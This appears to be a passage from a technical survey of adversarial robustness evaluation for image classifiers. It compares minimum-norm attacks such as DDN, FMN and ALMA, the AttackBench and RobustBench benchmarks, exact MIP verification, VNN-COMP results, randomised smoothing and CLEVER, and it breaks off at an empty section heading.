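In the linear example the gradient always points the right way, so only the perturbation's length matters. The length starts at 1 and grows by 5% a round until the sample first crosses the boundary in round 15, at a length of 2.079. DDN then shrinks the length to 1.975, which is too short to cross the boundary, and grows it to 2.074, which is long enough. Each pair of rounds multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly towards 2. After 30 more rounds the length is 2.002.

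The 5% figure comes from how computers store images. The smallest possible change moves one pixel by one of 255 brightness steps, and a hundred cuts of 5% reduce a length of 1 to roughly that size.

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the full Carlini–Wagner attack and with DeepFool on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ length of the successful perturbations, with the number of gradient computations in brackets.

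| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | DDN, 100 steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 (54,007) | 1.456 (100) | 1.969 (98) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.150 (100) | 0.180 (25) |
| ImageNet | 0.469 (21,309) | 0.383 (100) | 0.380 (41) |

DDN came close to or beat the older attack with less than a hundredth of the gradient computations. On ImageNet, it took under ten minutes instead of more than 35 hours. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST digits, but on ImageNet its median perturbation was shorter than DDN's. However, Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to whole brightness steps, which makes very short perturbations harder to find.

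DeepFool did much worse on a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial inputs. On MNIST, its perturbations for this network averaged 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN. At a perturbation budget of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy was 93.1% when measured with DeepFool alone, but 67.3% when measured with the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image.

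FMN, the attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends the idea to all four norms. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, the search starts with no limit on the perturbation's length, then alternates between tightening the limit when the image fools the network and moving the perturbation within the limit. The 2021 paper reported shorter perturbations than competing attacks in $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, but only perturbations of similar length in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Both *HO-FMN* and its forerunner, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), keep FMN's rule for the length but choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule automatically.

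### Adjusting the weight during the search

The weight in the Carlini–Wagner sum can also change during the search. A primal-dual method repeatedly moves the perturbation to reduce the weighted sum, then raises the weight if the label is still correct or lowers it if the label is wrong. In the linear example, the weight would settle at 0.8 and the perturbation's length at 2, without a separate run for each weight.

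*PDPGD* (2021), short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, is an attack of this kind. A separate "proximal" step reduces the norm without using the norm's gradient. For the $\ell_1$ norm, this step shrinks every change by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

An augmented Lagrangian method adds a further penalty, typically one that grows with the square of the remaining error. The textbook form finds the best perturbation for the current weight before updating the weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes this as too inefficient and introduces ALMA, an attack that updates both the perturbation and the weight at every step and smooths the weight with a moving average. ALMA also works with measures of size other than norms, such as CIEDE2000, a formula for colour differences, and LPIPS, which compares images by the inner features of a neural network.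 These measures may be closer to what a person notices than the four norms are.

### A smooth count of changed pixels

Counting altered values, as $\ell_0$ does, gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Reducing a change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change disappears altogether. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

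where $\sigma$ is a small positive number. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, an unchanged value adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the true count when most changes are either zero or fairly large, and it falls smoothly as a small change shrinks. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the approximation sharper. The attack works on the label until the image fools the network and then on the sum, switching back if the correct label returns.

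### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It takes many small gradient steps, and if a step exceeds the perturbation budget, it moves back to the nearest point within the budget. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its variant APGD$_t$ targets several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result.

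*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gets a minimal perturbation from APGD by running it at different budgets. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until the smallest working budget lies between two known values, then repeatedly tests the midpoint to narrow the range. Suppose the true distance is 0.3, the first budget is 1, and APGD succeeds whenever success is possible. It succeeds at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25, and succeeds at 0.375. After ten budgets, the smallest successful budget is 0.301.

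### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

The designers of a new attack usually compare it with older ones on networks, settings and computing budgets they choose themselves. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, puts 102 implementations of about 20 attacks through the same test. The implementations come from six software libraries and the original designers' code.

The team ran all 102 implementations on the full CIFAR-10 test set against five networks. One has no defence, one has a certified defence, and two use different forms of adversarial training. The fifth has a defence that obscures the gradients, so they no longer guide an attack well. For ImageNet, the team used 5,000 images, one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. They ran only 35 implementations there, having dropped some that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

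AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (which compute the scores) and backward passes (which compute gradients). An attack that uses one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. AttackBench enforces the limit without altering the attack's code. Once an attack has used up its passes, a wrapper around the network returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so further searching achieves nothing. The wrapper also records the best perturbation found, since some programs return only the last one.

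The score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, uses the robustness–perturbation curve. They pool the results of all the attacks, keep the shortest perturbation for each image, and draw the curve that a perfect choice among the attacks would give. With $A_a$ for the area under one attack's curve and $A_*$ for the area under the pooled curve, the score is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*},$$

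where $\rho$ is the network's ordinary accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. They measure both areas from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the shortest known perturbations have lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The area under the pooled curve is their average, 0.5, and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.8. If an attack finds the same lengths except for the second image, where it finds 0.6, its area is 0.55 and it scores (0.8 − 0.55)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 83%.

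A weakness of the score is that $\varepsilon_0$ depends on the single most robust image. If the fourth distance were 8 instead of 0.8 for both this attack and the pool, the attack would score 99% despite making the same mistake on the second image. A few very robust images can therefore make all the attacks look nearly equal.

In $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, DDN came first with 92.9%, level with APGD to one decimal place. DeepFool in its version from the Foolbox library scored 40.6%. The results for each network show where the difference arises:

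| Network | DDN | APGD | Carlini–Wagner | ALMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 82.8 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 96.6 | 81.3 | 62.5 | 27.1 |
| Obscured gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 | 79.0 | 37.6 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
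| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 40.6 |

On the undefended network, four of the five attacks are almost equally good. The attacks differ more on the defended networks. ALMA is the best of the five on two networks but does poorly on the one with obscured gradients. DeepFool nearly always changed the label, even where its score was 0.9%, but its perturbations there were far larger than necessary. The limit on passes also puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because its original settings call for tens of thousands of steps.

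In the other norms, σ-zero led in $\ell_0$ with 98.4%, PDPGD in $\ell_1$ with 93.2% and APGD$_t$ in $\ell_\infty$ with 97.6%. An attack's rank in one norm is a poor guide to its rank in another. PDPGD, for example, scored only 39.3% in $\ell_0$. The ImageNet results were similar, and σ-zero and DDN again came first in their norms. In $\ell_1$, however, APGD narrowly beat PDPGD, though it took three times as long.

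The benchmark's team includes designers of DDN, FMN, ALMA and σ-zero, so they were partly judging their own work. But their code is public, and APGD and PDPGD, which come from other groups, also did very well.

Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step does not depend on the gradient's size. All of them take large steps at first and smaller ones later. Few use sophisticated optimisers such as Adam, which the Carlini–Wagner attack uses. The team did not test each feature's contribution by removing it alone, so the list is only a plausible explanation. It fits DeepFool's failure on obscured gradients, since DeepFool sets its step length by dividing by the gradient's size.

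### The same attack in different software

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. In $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. The main difference was that, by default, ART's version starts from five random points at each budget, while the original starts from one. Extra starts normally strengthen an attack, but here they used up the 2,000 passes AttackBench allows before the search reached the smaller budgets. With unlimited passes, the gap might be much smaller.

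The original code did badly on ImageNet, scoring 36.2% in $\ell_2$ and 39.1% in $\ell_\infty$, while the version in AdvLib, a library by two members of the AttackBench team, scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, and AdvLib's version used a ratio of differences between logits. This is consistent with what Carlini and Wagner found about error terms in 2016.

Some programs differ from the published attack they are named after. Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, but according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the library's own report, ART's version of their attack uses plain gradient descent and searches for a good step size at each step. ART's version had an average $\ell_2$ score of 69.4% over the five CIFAR-10 networks, against 81.8% for AdvLib's. One version of DeepFool crashes on certain labels, and Foolbox's FMN can stop with an error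 in $\ell_0$.

Published comparisons from before AttackBench may have the same problem. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were five times as long as those from their own attack (0.85 against 0.17). Two years later, Rony and colleagues used the same network design and found a difference of only 16%. On ImageNet, where both teams attacked Inception v3, the two papers ranked the attacks in opposite order. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, so the software is a likely cause of the disagreement.

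AttackBench's own figures should also be read with some care. In $\ell_2$, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients, and "succeeded" on 5.2% of images, about the share that the undefended network misclassifies without any attack. By the score's definition, it should get close to 0, but the detailed results list 66.2%. The scores of the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image, show no such contradiction.

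A weak implementation of an attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat AttackBench's findings without new experiments. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and warn that a test with a faulty attack could lead to the approval of a system that a better attack would easily fool. They advise testers to examine an implementation before relying on it.

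### When a search misses what is there

Even a well-implemented attack can miss perturbations it is capable of finding. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found clear cases of this while studying a different question. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change but lets an attack concentrate it in a few pixels, so they also capped the change to any single value and ran APGD, FMN and a third attack, SLIDE, with progressively tighter caps.

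On networks without adversarial training, a cap of 32/255 or tighter on each change preserved at least 95% of the attack's success in all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The largest single change typically fell by 80%. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. Against two of them, APGD kept 95% of its success only without a cap.

On CIFAR-10, FMN fooled the network on about 92% of images when it enforced a cap of 16/255 during the search. When Shirian and colleagues instead ran FMN without a cap and clipped the finished perturbations to the same limit, it fooled the network on 3.8% of images. Clipping discards part of the perturbation, whereas a search under the cap can move that part to other pixels.

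Every perturbation that obeys a cap is also allowed without one, so a cap can never make a network easier to fool. Yet on 800 ImageNet photographs, APGD fooled one network on 63.5% without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed successful perturbations for at least 122 photographs. Part of the reason is that APGD didn't search enough. On another ImageNet network, it succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Five runs from different starting points raised these rates to 92.4% and 94.4%, which halved the gap from 4 to 2 percentage points.

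## How close do computed perturbations come to the true minimum?

Cinà and colleagues scored each attack against the shortest perturbations that any attack in their pool had found. If every attack misses the nearest part of the decision boundary, the best one still scores close to 100%. Measuring the gap to the true minimum requires a method that can prove no smaller perturbation causes an error. Exact solvers can do this for small networks. For larger ones, other methods give a lower bound on the distance, and the true minimum lies between that bound and the attack's result.

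### What a failed search leaves open

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a perturbation within the limit it searched, because it tests only some of the candidates. For example, if each pixel of an MNIST digit stored with 256 brightness levels can change by up to 0.1, it has at least 26 possible values, so there are more than $10^{1000}$ possible images. An attack that takes 1,000 steps tests about 1,000 of them.

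Gradients are supposed to make up for this by pointing the search towards the boundary. Gradient masking is the name for what happens when they fail to do so even though the boundary is close. Suppose a classifier has a single input value $x$ and the score

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(10(x - 0.3)),$$

where ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The label changes when the score reaches zero, at $x = 0.4$. But for every $x$ below 0.3 the score is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. A search that starts at $x = 0$ has no direction to follow, and DeepFool would have to divide by zero.

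Noisy gradients cause a similar problem. Suppose the score is $1 - 2x$, which has a constant slope of −2 and reaches zero at the boundary, $x = 0.5$. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ moves the boundary by no more than 0.005, but the slope then ranges from −12 to 8. It has the wrong sign at about 44% of points, including $x = 0$, where a small step to lower the score leads away from the boundary.

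Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list several causes of masking: operations with no usable derivative, random operations inside the network, and gradients that vanish or explode. They also report that masking has often misled researchers. Early adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method seemed to withstand white-box attacks until others showed that it relied on masking. Researchers also found that a group of defences relied on masking shortly after ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted them.

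Even with good gradients, finding the true minimum is hard in the worst case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a fooling perturbation within a given budget is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that fooling the network amounts to finding values that make the formula true. Trained networks may be much easier, but we can only find out by solving the problem for some of them.

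### Exact distances for ReLU networks

A ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest perturbation is a routine calculation. The problem is hard because there are so many on/off combinations.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, pass these choices to a general-purpose optimiser. Let a unit have input $z$, which lies between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, and output $y$. They describe it with four linear constraints and a switch $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

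$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$.

Many units need no switch. In the flat example above, let $x$ move by at most 0.2 from its start at 0. The unit's input, $10(x - 0.3)$, then stays between −5 and −1, so the unit is always off and the score is always 1. This proves that no perturbation of this size changes the label. With a budget of 0.5, the input ranges from −8 to 2 and the unit can be on or off, so the solver considers both cases. With the unit off, the score is 1. With it on, the score is $4 - 10x$, which reaches zero at 0.4. The solver thus finds the exact minimum even though the gradient at the starting point is zero.

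With $k$ undecided units there are up to $2^k$ combinations. Solvers avoid most of them by showing that a whole group cannot contain an error, but undecided units still matter far more than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1:

| Network | ReLU units | Undecided, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
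| The same design, trained on PGD's adversarial inputs | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different provable method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest, partly because the solver could not rule out any of the nine wrong labels in advance. For the other networks, it ruled out between three and seven. On the first network, the solver needed fewer than two branches per image on average, although 121 switches allow about $10^{36}$ combinations.

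Good limits on each unit's input are essential. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough limits quickly and refine them only if that might settle whether the unit is on or off. Computing the limits without the perturbation budget raised the average time on the first network from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

### How far above the minimum attacks end up

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made one of the first comparisons between an attack's results and exact minimum distances. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units and was 97% accurate. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten digits for each of the nine wrong labels. They then used an exact verifier, Reluplex, to check whether a closer adversarial example existed, and narrowed the range for the minimum distance by binary search until it was within 0.001.

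In $\ell_\infty$, 38 of the 90 searches finished, and in those the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a second copy of the network, trained on PGD's adversarial inputs, 81 searches finished, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. For both networks, the exact search improved on the attack by about 12% on average. The $\ell_1$ norm was harder for the verifier because it needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Only 6 of the $\ell_1$ searches finished on the ordinary network, too few to be useful, but 64 finished on the adversarially trained copy, where the gap was about 6%.

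In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent found that solution. Random first moves did not help much, so restarting the attack from random points may not close this kind of gap.

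The exact distances also show that adversarial training can increase robustness to attacks other than the one used in training. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, it raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. Because these minimums are exact, no future attack can find smaller perturbations for those images. In seven of the 35 searches, however, adversarial training made the minimum smaller.

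A modest average gap in distance can become a large error in robust accuracy, because many images may have their minimum just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss these. They trained the small convolutional network separately for four budgets and compared PGD's estimate of robust accuracy with the exact value:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
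|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

At the largest budget, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

The largest of these comparisons is more favourable to attacks. Marro and Lombardi used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. For each image they kept the best result from a pool of six attacks plus random noise, then computed the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance with Tjeng's solver. The pool's distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool did about as well (4.7% and 2.0%) and took 8 hours on one desktop, while the full experiment with the exact solver needed about 45,000 processor-core hours. The overestimate was consistent enough that a straight line fitted to the attack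 distances predicted the true ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 on average.

These results don't justify applying a correction of 2% to 5% to other networks. The tested networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ones for CIFAR-10 were at best 56% accurate. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images that the solver could not finish, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and nobody knows how well the attacks did on those. None of the networks in the three studies had a defence that obscures gradients, and attacks disagree most on networks that have one. The figures do suggest that a varied pool of attacks works well when nothing interferes with the gradients.

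### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. The leading ones now replace each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, rather than relying mainly on a general-purpose optimiser. They carry these lines through the network on a graphics card, which quickly gives a guaranteed lower bound on the correct label's lead. If that bound is above zero, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. Otherwise, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU into its two cases and tries again.

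The splitting makes the answer reliable whether or not the image is safe. Without it, a verifier can prove some images safe but gives no useful information about the rest. In tests by Tjeng and colleagues on small MNIST networks, the best lower bound from methods without splitting was less than half the true $\ell_\infty$ minimum.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on common tasks and hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 80% of 200 tasks on two networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It had 100 seconds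 per task, and the designers of the test had removed the images that a quick method could verify. On a similar network for slightly larger photographs, the best tool settled 89%.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties that any tool solved for this network, but some allowed only a single pixel to change. Architecture can matter more than size for verification. On two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 images safe against changes of one brightness step per pixel.

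In all of these tasks, a verifier checks whether an error exists within a given budget. To find the minimal perturbation, it must repeat this check several times at budgets closer and closer to the minimum, where the check is hardest.

Verifiers cannot always resolve every case, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with 10,000 test images each. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases unresolved. The worst result was for a wide CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, where it proved 60.3% of images safe and ran out of time on 14.3%. That network's robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. The range for a narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so these results do not establish which of the two is more robust.

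Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers penalised as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and an unfinished prototype had 955. A false proof is hard to catch because someone has to find a counterexample. For instance, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 vision-transformer images safe, 77 more than the winner. The test's designers had already removed images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and had ten penalised answers elsewhere, so its vision-transformer result warrants an independent check.

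Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Very close to the decision boundary, rounding can therefore change the label, and different software may give different answers for the same image.

### A certified radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It makes a new classifier out of the old one by taking a vote: add Gaussian noise to the image many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the vote cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

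$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. Since the runner-up class can have at most the remaining probability, $1 - p_A$, a simpler and slightly more conservative formula is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a winning label that gets at least 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the original classifier has a flat boundary and 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 0.64. Moving the image that far towards the boundary puts half of the copies on each side, so the vote is tied. The theorem shows that no other shape of boundary can make the winning label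 lose votes faster. It also shows that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. By comparison, the attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network in the previous section needed perturbations with an average length of only about 0.15.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network, used without the vote, may have a boundary right next to the image. The certificate is also not certain, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which uses one batch of noisy copies to pick the winning label and a second batch to compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with a confidence chosen in advance.

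If all 1,000 copies in the second batch get the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23 with noise of 0.5. With 100,000 copies, again all given the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91, so certifying large radii takes many copies. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may be wrong on average.

Smoothing works for any classifier that can be run many times, regardless of its architecture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits it with making certification possible on ImageNet, which other methods had been unable to do. More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

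### CLEVER: estimating a lower bound

A limit on how fast the scores can change also gives a lower bound. If the correct label leads by 3, and the lead can fall by no more than 2 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 1.5 away. The largest rate of change within a region is called the local Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly for a large network is very hard.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the Lipschitz constant instead. To compute their score, CLEVER, they sample random points in a ball around the image and calculate the length of the gradient of the lead at each point. They keep the largest value from each batch of points and fit these values with a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the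 Lipschitz constant, and dividing the lead by it gives the estimated distance. The method is practical for ImageNet networks, but the result is not a certified radius, because if the sample misses a steep region, the estimated constant is too small and the distance too large.

Goodfellow objected to this in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), arguing that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound and that gradient masking misleads CLEVER just as it misleads attacks. If a network first rounds every pixel to black or white, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so CLEVER samples only zero gradients and gives its highest possible score, however close the decision boundary is.

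Weng and colleagues responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. When a network transforms its input with a step that has no useful derivative, they use the derivative of a smooth approximation to that step, a technique that attackers already used against such defences. This handles the rounding example if the tester knows which step hides the gradient. The result is still an estimate, not a guarantee, because random sampling can miss a narrow region where the score drops steeply.

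## How are many perturbations turned into one robustness figure?

An attack gives one distance for each test image. To compare classifiers, researchers reduce these distances to a single figure. Which figure they use can change which classifier ranks as more robust.

### Mean, median, one budget or the whole curve

Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly. The images' exact distances to the decision boundary are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for model A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for model B.

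| Figure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Median distance | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
| Area under the curve up to 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Area under the whole curve | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The area under the whole robustness–perturbation curve equals the mean distance, because each of the five images adds a strip one fifth high and as long as its distance. The area up to a given budget equals the mean after every longer distance is shortened to that budget. Here A has the larger area for any budget between 0.1 and 0.9, and B has the larger area beyond that.

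The mean is sensitive to a few very robust images. If B's longest distance were 6.1 instead of 1.1, its mean would rise from 0.66 to 1.66, while its median would stay at 0.90. The median also works better when some searches fail and give no distance to average. Some comparisons of attacks average only the successful perturbations, which leaves out the images that were hardest for the attack.

Robust accuracy at one budget has the clearest practical meaning, but it can change quickly with the budget. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, ran the fast gradient sign method on DenseNet-161, an undefended ImageNet network. Its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 35.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3/256 and to 15.2% at 0.75/256. Both budgets are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image file, and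 saving the image to such a file would round the smaller change away.

Misclassified images complicate all of these figures. Cinà and colleagues point out that the area under the curve depends on a model's clean accuracy. If A also misclassified five other images, their distances would count as zero and its area would halve to 0.30. Averaging over only the correctly classified images avoids this, but mistakes can then raise the average. If B misclassified the two images closest to its boundary, its average over the remaining three would rise to 1.0.

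In practice the distances come from attacks, which can overestimate them. If an attack's distances were 20% too long for A but exact for B, A's measured mean would be 0.72 and A would appear more robust than B. A fair comparison therefore requires an attack that works about equally well on both models.

### One fixed test: AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a ratio of differences between logits. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. The last, Square, tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, so it can succeed when misleading gradients make the others fail. The user sets only the norm and the budget.

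RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences. Its organisers started it because thousands of papers on adversarial robustness had appeared and it was unclear which defences worked. They regard adaptive attacks as valuable, but RobustBench's early website described them as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. An adaptive attack has to be designed afresh for each defence, so one defence may score higher than another only because the designer of its attack had less skill or time.

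To make a fixed test more reliable, the organisers restrict the defences they accept. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem for each input. They argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, except for some with proofs of robustness. The ranking therefore provides little information about defences that rely on randomness or on cleaning up each image before classifying it.

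Designers can also adapt a defence to a fixed test, deliberately or not. The organisers therefore welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders. They list AutoAttack's result beside the best known robust accuracy (the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found).

As of 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. It is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. The best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in late 2020 was 65.87%. An ordinarily trained network in the 2026 table scored 0%. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table of 3 April, the best score at the same budget was 42.66%. Neither table had an entry from after 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

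With AutoAttack alone, the CIFAR-10 leader would have been a different model, at 75.28%. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network after training. Evaluators then attacked it with APGD and a smooth approximation to the added operation, and its robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%. The same thing happened to all three models with this addition:

| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
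|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, the modified network scored one to two percentage points higher than the original under AutoAttack, but lower than the original under the adapted attack. For most of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, the best known figure is within 0.15 points of AutoAttack's. This may mean that AutoAttack works well on them, or that nobody has tried hard to beat it.

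A robustness score also doesn't show how much clean accuracy a model loses. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. The CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture. The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The leader's clean accuracy of 93.68% is 5.8 points below the best ordinary model but only 1.1 below the much smaller ordinary network in the leaderboard's own table. Bunzel also calls the 75.28% model the most robust, but it ranks first only in the AutoAttack column.

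### Building an ensemble under a query limit

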